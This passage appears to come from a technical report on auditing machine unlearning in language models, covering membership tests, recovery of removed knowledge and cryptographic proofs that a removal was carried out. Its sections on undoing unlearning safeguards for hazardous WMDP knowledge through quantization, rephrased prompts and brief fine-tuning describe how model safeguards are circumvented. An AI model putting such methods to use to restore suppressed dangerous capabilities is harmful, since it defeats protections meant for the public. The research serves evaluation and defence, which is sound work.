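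Gulati and Wunder judge each training run separately. A method passes if every run meets all four conditions and fails if no run does. Any other result is inconclusive.

The shift condition is lenient, since a model can keep almost half of the loss advantage it gained from the forget set and still pass. It also sets no upper limit on the shift, so the membership condition is needed to detect a model that predicts the customer's transcripts worse than a retrained model would. *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* (2025) treats removing too little and removing too much as separate risks, and a certificate would be clearer if it reported both.

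Gulati and Wunder call their membership limits engineering tolerances. With 200 forget records and 300 comparison records, about 6% of perfect removals would fall outside those limits by chance, assuming independent scores and a true AUC of 0.5. If the forget set were one customer's 20 transcripts, about 45% would fall outside them, so the company can hardly use this test on her deletion alone. It could test its deletion method on several hundred records and certify that it used the same method for her, although her transcripts may be harder to remove than most.

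### No approximate method passed

Gulati and Wunder tested three kinds of approximate unlearning, each limited to 100 updates. The first alternates gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. The second, negative preference optimisation, also lowers the probability of the forget records, but uses a bounded loss meant to prevent runaway damage to the model. The third, SCRUB, trains a copy of the model to match the original's outputs on the retain set and differ from them on the forget set.

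On ArxivMIA with Llama, exact retraining met all four conditions in all three runs. None of the approximate methods met all four at any setting tested. Gradient ascent changed the model too little at weak settings and damaged it at strong ones.

The membership test alone would have missed the damage gradient ascent did to the model. Four of the seven strengths of gradient ascent had an average AUC inside the limits, but in those four, perplexity on the retain set rose by a factor of between 12.7 and 49 million. A model that can no longer predict any text doesn't predict the forget set unusually well, so it scores well on the membership test. With the matched BookMIA group, strong gradient ascent scored closer to 0.5 than exact retraining did (0.501 against 0.523), but it broke the utility limit in every run.

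Averages over several runs can also mislead, because the company would have to serve one of the models, not their average. For one weaker setting, the average shift and average perplexity both met their limits, but only one of the three models met both, and none passed the membership test.

Averaging across different measures carries a similar risk. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) summarises a method by its average distance from the retrained model on four measures, three of accuracy and one of membership. Distances of 0, 0, 0 and 20 points give the same average as four distances of 5, even if the 20-point distance is on the membership measure.

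The three methods failed in these tests but may work in other settings, since the tests covered only two models of 1 to 1.5 billion weights, rank-16 adapters and three runs per setting. The exactly retrained models also trained for 150 steps instead of 186 because they had fewer records, so some of their difference from the original may come from the shorter training rather than the missing data.

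If the company can afford to retrain the model for a request, it should serve the retrained model. The audit is useful when the company can retrain a few times to check a cheaper method that it will then use for many requests.

### When deletions are rare

An auditor may also want to check which records the company removed. If the company keeps the old model, the auditor can measure how much the loss on each record changed. Gulati and Wunder tried this with exact retraining, and their two best detectors separated deleted records from retained ones with AUCs between 0.9936 and 0.9999.

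Those figures hide how often a flagged record is a mistake. Let π be the share of records that the company deleted, *t* the share of deleted records that the detector flags, and *f* the share of other records that it flags wrongly. Then

precision = π*t* ÷ (π*t* + (1 − π)*f*)

Suppose the company deleted 200 of 1,000 records. The auditor flags the 200 with the largest change in loss and is right about 190. Then *t* is 0.95, *f* is 10 ÷ 800, or 0.0125, and the precision is 95%. If the company had deleted only one record for every 100 it kept, the same error rates would give

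0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 100 × 0.0125) = 43%

More than half of the flagged records would be false alarms. Gulati and Wunder calculate that the two best detectors would have a precision of 36.5% to 79.3% at this ratio. These figures are projections, since the error rates might change in real use. Even so, a flag alone would be poor evidence that the company deleted a particular customer's data.

The two detectors performed almost equally well. The one that needs only the change in loss took 0.067 seconds per record, compared with 0.108 for the other, which also needs the model's gradients. Both require the old model. An insider with that model and a list of customers could use the detectors to work out who had asked for deletion.

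### The game-based framework of 2024

*Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (Tu, Hu and Ma, 2024) had already addressed unfair comparison groups in another way. It describes the test as a game like those used in cryptography. A challenger randomly splits the data into a retain set, a forget set and an unused set the same size as the forget set. The challenger trains a model on the retain and forget sets, then unlearns the forget set. An adversary receives the updated model and some records, and guesses whether the records came from the forget set or the unused set.

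The adversary's advantage is the absolute value of the average difference, over all possible splits, between how often it answers "forget set" for forget records and for unused ones. Unlearning quality is 1 minus the largest advantage any efficient adversary can achieve. A retrained model always scores 1, because every record is in the forget set as often as in the unused set, so any bias cancels out.

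Nobody can try every split of a large data set, so Tu and colleagues use two splits, with the forget and unused sets exchanged in the second. They illustrate this swap test with six records, A to F. On a retrained model, an attack gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8, respectively, of being in the forget set. It classifies records at 0.5 or above as members of the forget set, in this case A, E and F.

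- If A, B and C are the forget set, the attack picks one of the three forget records and two of the three unused ones. The difference is −1/3.
- If D, E and F are the forget set, it picks two forget records and one unused one. The difference is +1/3.

The average is zero, as it should be. If a poor unlearning method leaves the probability of each forget record 0.1 too high, the attack also picks B in the first split, which raises the average to 1/6 and lowers the quality to 5/6. An error of 0.2 lowers the quality to 2/3.

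Subtracting the retrained model's accuracy from the tested model's would work less well. With D, E and F as the forget set, the attack makes the same six guesses for all three models, so the poor methods would look perfect.

The swap test cancels a bias that Gulati and Wunder's check can only detect. But it requires the company to train and unlearn twice, once with the unused records in the training data. The company would not serve the second model, so the result describes the unlearning method rather than the served model. The quality score also does not measure usefulness. A model that gives the same answer to every input would score 1, so the company would still need the shift and utility conditions.

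The score also depends on how strong the attacks are. In tests on CIFAR-10, a model with no unlearning scored 0.587, which Tu and colleagues attribute partly to weak attacks. A certificate that reports a quality score should therefore also give the score before removal. The best approximate method, selective synaptic dampening, scored 0.888. Its ordinary AUC was 0.756, further from 0.5 than the untreated model's 0.620, so it did better than the untreated model on the quality score but worse on AUC.

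### Records that an average hides

An AUC averages over the whole forget set, so it can stay near 0.5 even when an attack exposes a few records. Suppose the forget set holds 200 customers' records, and the attack identifies ten of them with certainty but can only guess about the other 190. The AUC is then only 0.025 above 0.5, well inside Gulati and Wunder's limits.

Other researchers have therefore used attacks to test individual records. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) introduced U-LiRA, which compares a particular record's scores on models that unlearned it with its scores on models that never trained on it. In one experiment, U-LiRA could still tell the two groups of models apart with more than 75% accuracy when unlearning stopped. Continuing to unlearn could make a record easier to detect again.

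Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, separate two questions that earlier tests had combined. An unlearning method can do well on one and badly on the other. The first is whether an attacker with access to the unlearned model can tell a removed record from one the model never trained on. The second is whether an evaluator can tell the unlearned model's response to a record from a retrained model's.

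They also argue that random forget sets make methods look safer than they are, so they place easily memorised records among ordinary ones. Against a method based on gradient ascent, their attack identified at least 20% of the targeted images while wrongly flagging 1% of unused ones. The figure reached 54% for short text sequences, compared with 1% for guessing. An auditor could add this measure to Gulati and Wunder's procedure, but would have to train many extra models.

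*A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) found that changing the attack could reverse which of two unlearning methods looked better. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) extends the membership inference game to three classes of record, because unlearning may also expose records outside the forget set.

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, doubt that a failed attack can show forgetting at all. They argue that unlearning can move a record's internal features to a region that neither training records nor unused records occupy, where an ordinary attack may label the record "unused". They instead treat the features of the forget set as a mixture of the two known groups and estimate the share that resembles unused records, which requires no extra models. But if unlearned records lie outside both groups, a mixture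 of those groups describes them badly. The share also cannot exceed 100%, so it cannot show that a method went too far. The estimate still needs a fair set of unused records, so it does not avoid the comparison problem.

### What a pass allows the company to claim

If a method passes Gulati and Wunder's audit in all three runs, the result applies only to fine-tuning and to the tested version of the model. A stronger membership attack might still succeed. The audit does not test whether the customer's phone number can be extracted or whether further training can bring it back.

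The company could write, "In three test runs, our membership test could not separate the removed records from comparable unused ones, the model's loss on the removed records moved at least halfway to a retrained model's loss, and perplexity on other text rose by no more than 10%."

It could not write: "The model has forgotten your data."

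## Testing whether the knowledge can be recovered

To test whether a stranger could still get the customer's phone number from the assistant, the company can ask the assistant for it. If the assistant declines or gives a wrong number, the company has shown at most that the number is suppressed, not that it has been removed from the model. An answer reveals only the words the model ranked highest, and the right number may have ranked just below them.

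Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal by the weights instead of the answers. Suppose the customer's number had ended in 7 rather than 4. If unlearning has removed the number, the resulting weights should not differ in any predictable way between the two cases. They write this as

*I*(*U*(θ), *Y*) = 0

where *Y* is the answer, θ the trained weights and *U* the unlearning method. *I* is the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

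Nobody can calculate this for billions of weights, so an auditor has to try to extract the answer from the model. The auditor can reword the question, read the model's internal signals, compress the weights or train the model a little further. Each method needs more access or effort than the one before.

Every such test also needs a never-taught model for comparison, meaning one that has never been exposed to the knowledge in any form, because guesses and hints can also produce right answers. For the phone number, the company's reference model can be used if neither the base model's training data nor the husband's call contains the number.

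### Rephrased questions

Anyone who can use the assistant can test for the knowledge by rewording a question. The company could ask which number a courier should call about the customer's order, ask in another language, or supply the first few digits of the number and let the model continue. Deeb and Roger cite work by Lynch and colleagues in which changing the format of the questions recovered some of the information from a model that had supposedly unlearned Harry Potter.

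If the prompt supplies nine of the ten digits, a model that was never taught them will still get the last one right about one time in ten. Multiple-choice questions also give away answers. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always picking the longest option scored 46% on the biology part of WMDP, a benchmark of four-option questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, compared with 25% for random guessing. They dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a separate test in which the model was never shown the options side by side.

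Hints can even help an unlearned model more than the original. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) tested whether models could produce well-known algorithms after unlearning them. Without hints, 9 of the 20 algorithms were never produced by any of the three models. With detailed hints, unlearned versions of Qwen3-4B produced two of the algorithms in 37.5% and 18.8% of attempts, compared with 0.8% and 0.0% for the original model. The unlearned versions are very unlikely to have retained more knowledge than the original, so they probably worked out the answers from the hints.

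According to *PrivUn* (2026), the standard benchmarks test only against people who read a model's outputs. Someone with a copy of the weights can do more.

### Internal probes

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer passes on a list of numbers called a hidden state. A probe tests whether the answer can be recovered from those numbers, regardless of the model's output. *LUMOS* (2026) describes a common kind, the linear probe. The tester pairs each question once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, records the hidden state at the end of each pair, and trains a simple classifier to tell right from wrong. If the classifier also works on new questions, the hidden states contain information about which answers are correct.

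A failed probe is weak evidence that the knowledge has been removed. Deeb and Roger cite models treated with RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), a method that pushes the hidden states for unwanted topics towards a random direction. Probes on these models score poorly, yet carefully written prompts can still extract the knowledge.

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, built a probe that needs no classifier. They ask about a person without naming them and use only the questions on which the model stays silent about the target. For each hidden state in the middle and later layers, they estimate how the remaining layers would transform it and which tokens it would favour. The knowledge counts as accessible if a token from the person's name appears among the top ten. They then place the result on a scale:

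access = (unlearned model's rate − never-taught model's rate) ÷ (original model's rate − never-taught model's rate)

Suppose the name appears for 60% of the questions in the original model, 10% in the never-taught model and 40% in the unlearned model. The access score is then (40 − 10) ÷ (60 − 10), or 0.6.

Song and colleagues applied this to 398 publicly released models that had unlearned a tenth of the invented authors in TOFU. In 85% of the models, the name surfaced more often than in the never-taught model, and in 73% the difference was statistically significant. Models trained to answer "I don't know" had a median score of 1.00, so by this measure the knowledge was as accessible as before unlearning. Models treated with negative preference optimisation had a median of 0.00, though about a quarter were still significantly above the never-taught level.

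Models with higher access scores recovered the knowledge faster when the team trained them further. But the scores did not predict which facts would return, so the company could not use them to reassure one particular customer. The scores also stopped working as a warning once a developer trained a model to lower them. Models trained this way scored lower but then recovered more of the knowledge. A developer should therefore not train on the test that an auditor will use.

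### Compressing the weights

Companies often quantize a model, which means rounding its weights to fewer possible values, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. This can accidentally undo unlearning. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested unlearning methods that also try to preserve the model's other abilities. At full precision, the unlearned models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, compared with 83% after quantization to 4 bits.

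The explanation lies in the spacing of the rounded values. With *N* bits,

spacing = largest absolute weight in the group ÷ 2^(*N* − 1)

If the largest weight is 200, as in Zhang and colleagues' illustration, the values a weight can be rounded to are 25 apart at 4 bits and 1.5625 apart at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 30 to 33. At 4 bits both numbers round to 25 and the change disappears, but at 8 bits they round to 29.6875 and 32.8125, so the change remains. Unlearning methods that preserve other abilities usually make small changes to the weights, and 4-bit rounding erases many of them.

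Part of the test used the Harry Potter novels as the forget set. The scores below measure, on a scale from 0 to 100, how closely each model's continuations of passages from the books matched the original text.

| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the books | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, held close to the original on other text | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
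| Negative preference optimisation, held close in the same way | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

At full precision, the two constrained methods look slightly better than retraining. The retrained model's score barely changed under compression, so the jump in the other two models' scores came from knowledge that was still in their weights. Gradient ascent alone passes at every precision, but the model it produced scored zero on the material it was supposed to keep.

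Newer methods can pass this test. One described in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) scored 0.87 on the same kind of book test at 4 bits, compared with 14.00 for a retrained model. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) applies the unlearning through LoRA adapters because rounding erases small changes spread over all the weights.

Passing a 4-bit compression test does not show that the knowledge is gone. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that redirects the model's hidden states while it runs and leaves all its weights unchanged. The method holds up well at 4 bits because it works directly on the compressed model. It lowered a 7-billion-weight model's score on WMDP's cyber-security questions from 43.10 to 26.47, close to guessing.

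The company should run this test on the version it serves. If customers get a 4-bit assistant, a result from the full-precision model is weak evidence about what they use.

### Brief further training

The most demanding test is to train the unlearned model a little more and check whether the knowledge returns. The simplest design trains on the forget set itself. In *BLADE* (2026), for example, a method that leaked almost nothing when questioned did worse after one pass of training on the forget set. But training on the customer's phone number teaches the model that number, so a correct answer afterwards doesn't show whether the model had retained it or just relearned it.

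Deeb and Roger avoid this by splitting the forget set. They choose facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and apply unlearning to all of them. Then they retrain the model on some of the facts and test it on the others. If the model recovers the held-out answers, it still had that knowledge after unlearning, because the facts used for retraining couldn't have taught it those answers.

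Their main experiments used Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. They trained on 628 facts for up to six passes and tested on 157, in two runs with different splits. The original model received the same training, and they measured

recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts ÷ original model's accuracy on them

For facts learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods tested, at settings that reduced the model's accuracy elsewhere by no more than 5%.

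The comparison with a model that was never taught the facts used invented birthdays, which could not have appeared in pretraining data. After training on some of the birthdays, this model got at most 31.2% of the others right on four-option questions, where guessing would get 25%. The training therefore revealed little or nothing about the held-out answers.

The recovery rate does not subtract that baseline, so some results are hard to interpret. When Deeb and Roger first taught the model the birthdays by fine-tuning and then unlearned them, two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%. If the original model scored 90%, a never-taught model at 31.2% would also have a "recovery rate" of 35%, so these two methods may really have removed the birthdays. A certificate should instead use the scale from the access score, with all three models measured after the same further training. On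 that scale, 0 means no more recovery than in a never-taught model.

The birthday results also suggest that knowledge from fine-tuning is easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining. A method that a company has tested on invented customers may therefore work less well on the forum post in the base model.

According to Deeb and Roger, training on some facts can bring back others because unlearning often teaches a model one general habit of withholding knowledge, which a few examples are enough to break. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, a 2026 study of small networks with interpretable weights, supports this explanation. Even unrelated training brought erased knowledge back, and nearly all of the weight change was in the direction that reversed the erasure.

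Deeb and Roger tried to defeat their own test with a model that withheld some birthdays but gave others from the same list. Its accuracy on the withheld birthdays was 35% after unlearning, but further training quickly returned it to 83%. They concede that the test could miss facts hidden in separate places in the model. The test also requires independent facts, so it doesn't suit a skill such as programming, which can't be divided into them.

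For the support company, phone numbers suit the test well. Suppose 200 customers have left. The company can train the unlearned model on the numbers of 160 of them and ask it for the other 40, then do the same with the reference model. It has to run the test before it destroys its copy of the numbers.

A small gain in accuracy after further training can mislead in two ways. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) shows both among 11 versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, each evaluated after an attempt to unlearn the WMDP topics. The version treated with RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy. Some others regained almost nothing because unlearning had barely changed them, and others recovered little because unlearning had ruined them. The auditor therefore needs the accuracy before and after, as well as a check that the model still works.

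### Altered, distilled and filtered models

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested what happens when an unlearned model matches a never-taught model's outputs almost perfectly. They trained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, with Korean as the knowledge to remove. The never-taught model was trained only on the English. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the never-taught model's outputs in both languages until the two models' outputs hardly differed.

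When trained on Korean for up to 500 steps, the copy learned it much faster than the never-taught model did. A second copy, which started from random weights and learned from the same outputs, was almost as slow as the never-taught model. The two copies behaved nearly identically before this training, so it would have been hard to tell them apart by questioning alone.

Training a fresh model to copy another is called distillation. Lee and colleagues found that it also helps when the model being copied is an ordinary unlearned one, since the new model picks up the behaviour and leaves most of the hidden knowledge behind. It costs a lot of computation, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model instead of starting again:

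new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random noise

A larger α destroys more of the old weights and requires more repair by distillation. β sets the scale of the noise and mattered less. At its strongest setting, the method produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% as much computation. The method needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

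The gain was less clear for Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights on the WMDP topics. The treated model was harder to retrain, but it scored 4.88% lower on a general knowledge test, and other methods reached a similar balance. Lee and colleagues suspect they distilled it too briefly, on the equivalent of 0.015% of its original training data.

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering the training data with adding safeguards later, at a larger scale. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents because they contained terms linked to hazardous biology. Apart from whatever the filter missed, the filtered models are close to models that were never taught the material. The team also applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This method trains adapters to divert the hidden states for unwanted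 topics, so it is another case of adapters that suppress knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained each model on up to 305 million tokens of text on the filtered topics, over 10,000 steps. They report that the filtered models resisted this training more than ten times better than the models with added safeguards. Most earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps.

Their most telling comparison trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text that was not chosen to teach the topic. This quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) states the same expectation for unlearning in general, that harmless training tends to bring the target back in an unlearned model but should not do so in a retrained one.

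The filtered models, however, answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, which is consistent with Shumailov and colleagues' argument about "ununlearning". Circuit breaking helped against this, but no combination of defences withstood further training combined with a supplied passage.

The advantage of filtering training data over RMU seems to grow with model size. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), a model trained without the relevant documents needed 1.5 times as many tokens to regain the unwanted ability as an RMU-treated model with 1.8 billion weights. A model trained on text with individual tokens removed needed 13 times as many. The gap was smaller for smaller models.

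### Is resistance to further training a fair standard?

A determined user with the weights and a textbook can teach almost any model the subject, including one that never knew it. Almost every model would therefore fail a test that required it to be unable to relearn the material. Deeb and Roger make a related objection to tests that only count training steps. If a model can answer questions on the subject after 100 steps, a tester without a baseline can't tell whether the training revealed old knowledge or taught new knowledge. Some methods also just make training slower. Deeb and Roger accept that safety may not require removing the knowledge if it is hard enough to reach.

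The test is most justified when the weights are public, because the developer cannot recall the copies and people will fine-tune them for their own purposes. If a little harmless training restores the knowledge, users may restore it without meaning to.

Comparing an unlearned model with a never-taught one settles part of this dispute. If the unlearned model relearns faster under the same training, some trace of the knowledge probably remained. But relearning no faster doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, as Glarou and Jaggi (2026) show in *DETER*. They trained models on web text with the most medical documents filtered out. For some models, they also interrupted training every 50 steps for a step of gradient ascent on a portion of the removed documents. Then they counted how much medical text each model needed to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. The figures are for models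 with 1.03 billion weights.

| Preparation | Tokens of further training | Relative to document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1.0 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2 |
| Document filtering with gradient ascent throughout | 2.09 million | 20.4 |

The model that was hardest to teach had been trained in reverse on medical documents, while the model that never used those documents was the easiest. Greater resistance than in a never-taught model therefore shows that something in the weights obstructs learning. This resistance is useful protection for a published model, but it isn't evidence that the knowledge is gone.

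A filtered model resisted relearning for 100,000 tokens here, but for hundreds of millions in O'Brien and colleagues' tests. The models and filters differed, and so did the measures. This test measured how well the model predicted medical text, which can improve as the model picks up vocabulary and style, whereas O'Brien and colleagues asked about specific facts. Two certificates that both report "resistance to relearning" may therefore not be comparable.

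The objection that a user could teach the knowledge anew also matters more for some requests than for others. Nobody can teach the assistant the customer's phone number without already having it, so the fair test for her request is whether training on other people's numbers brings hers back. The result should match that of a model that was never taught her number. Material for a dangerous capability may be available elsewhere, so for that kind of request the developer should report how much training an attacker would need to produce the capability, and how much a never-taught model would need.

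### Reporting the budget

A test budget is the access, data, training and attempts the tester was allowed. The example below, with invented results, shows how the company might report its phone-number test.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Assistant version 3.2, at full precision and at 4 bits |
| Questions | 50 wordings for each number, 20 attempts at each |
| Further training | Numbers of 160 departed customers, none of whom is among the 40 tested |
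| Amount | Six passes, 960 examples in all |
| Settings | Four learning rates, three runs of each; the highest recovery counts |
| Unlearned model | 1 of 40 numbers recovered |
| Never-taught model, same training | 0 of 40 |
| Original model, same training | 36 of 40 |

The settings matter because a badly chosen learning rate can make any model look resistant to recovery. Lee and colleagues tried several learning rates and kept the strongest result at each stage. The report should also give the assistant's score on ordinary questions.

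Someone is very unlikely to guess a ten-digit number by chance, so recovering even 1 of 40 shows that the company failed to remove that customer's number. Recovering none of the 40 would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true recovery rate of up to about 7%.

A model that passes at a small budget may still fail at a larger one. A failure holds at every larger budget, because an attacker with more resources can repeat the smaller attack. When models had not recovered by the end of the training allowed, Song and colleagues recorded the recovery time as unknown beyond that point rather than as never. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, methods designed to resist relearning deteriorated further between 40 and 500 steps.

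The company also cannot safely extrapolate the curve, because a flat stretch doesn't show where it will end. An auditor who stopped testing Glarou and Jaggi's most resistant model at one million tokens would have passed it, but at 2.09 million tokens it predicted medical text as well as a model that had never been filtered.

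## Proving that the removal was carried out

Membership tests and attempts to recover a phone number measure the effect of a removal, but they do not establish what the company did. A company that has removed nothing can still pass tests of its model's outputs. A customer may therefore also ask for proof of execution, which is evidence that the company ran the stated procedure on the stated data and now serves the resulting model. Such proof does not show that the procedure was effective, because a company can faithfully carry out a method that removes very little.

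### Why the weights cannot settle it

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that inspecting a model's weights cannot prove that training left a record out, because training with the record and training without it can produce the same weights.

Training software averages the gradients of a batch of records and moves the weights in proportion to that average. Different batches can have the same average. Suppose a model has one weight and the customer's record has a gradient of 5. If the other record in its batch has a gradient of 1, the average is 3. Two other customers' records with gradients of 2 and 4 also average 3, so they would have moved the weight by the same amount. The company can replace the original batch with those two records in its training log, and every weight in the log will still be correct.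 Thudi and colleagues call this forging. The company has changed only its log, yet its model meets any definition of unlearning that requires no more than that training without her record could have produced these weights.

A training log does not prove that a company removed a customer's record. In a proof of learning, which researchers designed to show who trained a model, the trainer saves the weights at intervals, along with the batches and settings that led from one set to the next. A verifier recomputes the steps and accepts each one whose result is within a small tolerance of the next saved weights. Such a log would be hard to invent for a thief who has only the final model, but a company that wants to avoid unlearning already has the real log and has to alter only the steps that used the customer's record.

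Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning has to be defined by the procedure that produced the model, and that someone outside the company has to check that the company followed it. They apply this to certified unlearning too, since the (ε, δ) bound holds only if the company ran the algorithm.

### How far the argument reaches

The proof that forged logs exist relies on large batches resembling one another. Let σ² be the variance of the update from a single record, summed over all the weights. For a batch of *b* records,

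P(the batch's update is at least *r* from the average update) ≤ σ² / (*br*²)

With σ = 1 and *r* = 0.1, this limit is 10% for batches of 1,000 and 0.1% for batches of 100,000. Two batches that are both within *r* of the average are within 2*r* of each other, so a verifier with a tolerance of 2*r* would accept either. As the batches grow, the probability that a completely different data set can match the whole log within that tolerance approaches 1.

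The proof assumes that the records come independently from one distribution and that the provider can choose the batch size and keep collecting records. It does not show how to find a forged log. It also needs a tolerance above zero, which Thudi and colleagues justify by noting that computers round numbers. This assumption is the weakest, because a company that fixes its hardware and software can sometimes make training repeat bit for bit, and a verifier could then demand an exact match. That would almost certainly rule out a batch that was merely similar, though a duplicate of the customer's record would still pass.

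Thudi and colleagues tested forging on LeNet-5, an early image network, using handwritten digits. For individual training steps that had used a chosen image, they drew random batches without that image and kept the one whose update was closest to the original. With batches of 1,000, the resulting weights were within about 0.000001 of the logged ones. When they drew the replacement batches from only 1,000 of the 60,000 images, the distance stayed below 0.0001.

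These distances are small partly because one image has little effect in a batch of 1,000. At the learning rate Thudi and colleagues used, 0.01, it contributes only 0.00001 times its own gradient to the step. Whether a verifier would accept the forged step depends on how much honest recomputation varies, and they do not specify that tolerance. They tested a sample of single steps and acknowledge that some checking schemes might detect the attack.

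Weights can provide strong evidence that training used a record, but they cannot prove that training left it out. If someone extracts the customer's phone number from the assistant and no other record contains it, a log that omits her transcripts is not credible, even if every step checks out.

### Replaying the training from a log

The main method in *Unlearning at Scale* makes training repeatable, so that a company can run it again without certain records. For each small batch, the software writes a 32-byte log entry. Each entry holds a hash of the ordered record numbers, the random seed, the learning rate, the number of updates so far, the number of records, a marker for the end of an update and a checksum. A separate file with restricted access links each hash to its records, so the log contains no text. For 800,000 batches, the log takes up about 25.6 MB.

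To remove the customer's transcripts, the company would

1. load a checkpoint saved before any of her transcripts affected the weights, including the optimiser state,
2. read the log in order and leave her transcripts out of each batch, and
3. train on the remaining records with the logged seeds and learning rates, skipping any update that has no records left.

The result is bit-for-bit identical to retraining only if the hardware, the software versions and the division of work among processors are the same as before, and if removing a record does not change the random numbers that the other records receive. Before accepting deletion requests, the company trains for 100 steps twice and checks that the results are identical.

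The loss must also be a sum over records. Suppose a batch holds three records with gradients 2, 4 and 6, and the last is the customer's. Leaving hers out of a sum subtracts exactly 6 from the batch's gradient, but with an average the software would also divide by two instead of three, which changes how much the other customers' records count.

The reference model is retrained with gaps where the customer's records were. Ordinary training software might close those gaps by regrouping the remaining records, which would produce a slightly different model. A certificate that claims identical weights therefore has to specify the kind of retraining.

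X tested the replay on tiny-gpt2, a very small language model, on an ordinary processor. In a run that met all the conditions, the hashes of the weights and of the optimiser state matched those of a model retrained without the forget set. This shows that the mechanism can work, but the replay made only two updates and the retraining four. X has not demonstrated the mechanism on several graphics processors, where results are harder to repeat. The guarantee does not cover a model compressed after training, so a company serving a 4-bit assistant would need to show separately how it produced that version.

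An earlier run of 200 updates started from a checkpoint that some of the 45 forget records had already influenced, so the replayed weights differed from the retrained ones, as expected, by up to about 0.029. The replayed model's membership score was 0.423 and the exactly retrained model's was 0.411. X acknowledges that both fall outside the range around 0.5 required before the company may serve a model. The procedure falls back on exact replay when a method that needs less computation fails this test, but here even a perfect replay would have failed, and a company following the rule would have withheld a correct model. The fault probably lies in the choice of comparison records.

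Replay can also take longer than X's worst-case budget, which the preprint gives as the spacing between checkpoints multiplied by the time per step. That limit holds only if the records first entered training after the last checkpoint. If the support company trained its adapter in three passes over all the transcripts, the customer's transcripts appeared in the first pass, so the replay would have to repeat at least the other two.

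### What matching hashes and a signature establish

X's software saves the result of the comparison as an "equality proof", a file that lists the hashes of both models, the state of both optimisers and the number of updates. Producing this file requires a retrained model, and a company that has one could serve that model instead. The file is therefore more useful as a test of the replay software than as evidence of a particular removal.

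To check how the company handled one customer's request, an auditor could run the replay twice. The first replay would use the complete log and should reproduce the old model's hash, which ties the log to the model the company used to serve. The second would leave out the forget set and should reproduce the new model's hash. The first replay needs the customer's transcripts, so the company could not destroy them until the audit was over.

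The company also writes the log, and could write a different one after a deletion request arrives. Checksums detect accidental damage, and X recommends hashes made with a secret key, but neither prevents forgery by a company that holds the key. The company should deposit a hash of each section of the log with an outside party during training, before it knows who will request deletion. If the auditor also requires exact matches, the company has little room for forgery.

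X's design records every removal in a signed manifest, a permanent file to which the company can only add entries. Each entry gives the request, a summary of the forget set and its near-duplicates, the method, the test results and identifiers for the files involved. The signature shows who made the entry and that nobody has altered it since, but the entry may still be false. X built and tested a prototype of the replay mechanism, but not the complete controller that would choose a method for each request.

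### Cryptographic proof of the procedure

An auditor who repeats the training needs access to the data and the weights. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) describes a protocol that lets the company keep both private. It uses a SNARK, a cryptographic proof that lets a verifier check that a computation was carried out correctly on inputs fixed in advance.

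The company and its customers first agree on procedures for training and unlearning, which can include the random seed. In each later round, the company either adds records or deletes them. It then publishes hashes of the model, the training state, the list of training records and the list of deleted records, along with a proof that the agreed procedure produced the new model and that no record is on both lists. Deleted records stay on their list permanently, and a customer who asked for deletion also receives a proof that her record is on it.

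Eisenhofer and colleagues define security as a game against a dishonest company. The company wins if

- it proves that it deleted a record in one round,
- the same record is in its training data in a later round, and
- every proof passes.

The definition also requires anyone who can produce valid proofs to know the data sets behind them, so the company cannot win with invented hashes. Eisenhofer and colleagues prove that, if the hash function and the proof system are secure, no feasible attack has more than a negligible chance of winning.

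The game is about lists of records and does not measure what the model still reveals. The protocol accepts any unlearning procedure that the parties agree on, including gradient ascent. A customer could therefore hold a valid "proof of unlearning" even if the method left most of her data's influence in the model.

The table shows the time needed for models trained in three passes on 100 records of ten numbers each. Each removal takes out ten records.

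| Computation | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, training | 4 min 32 s | 1 min 36 s |
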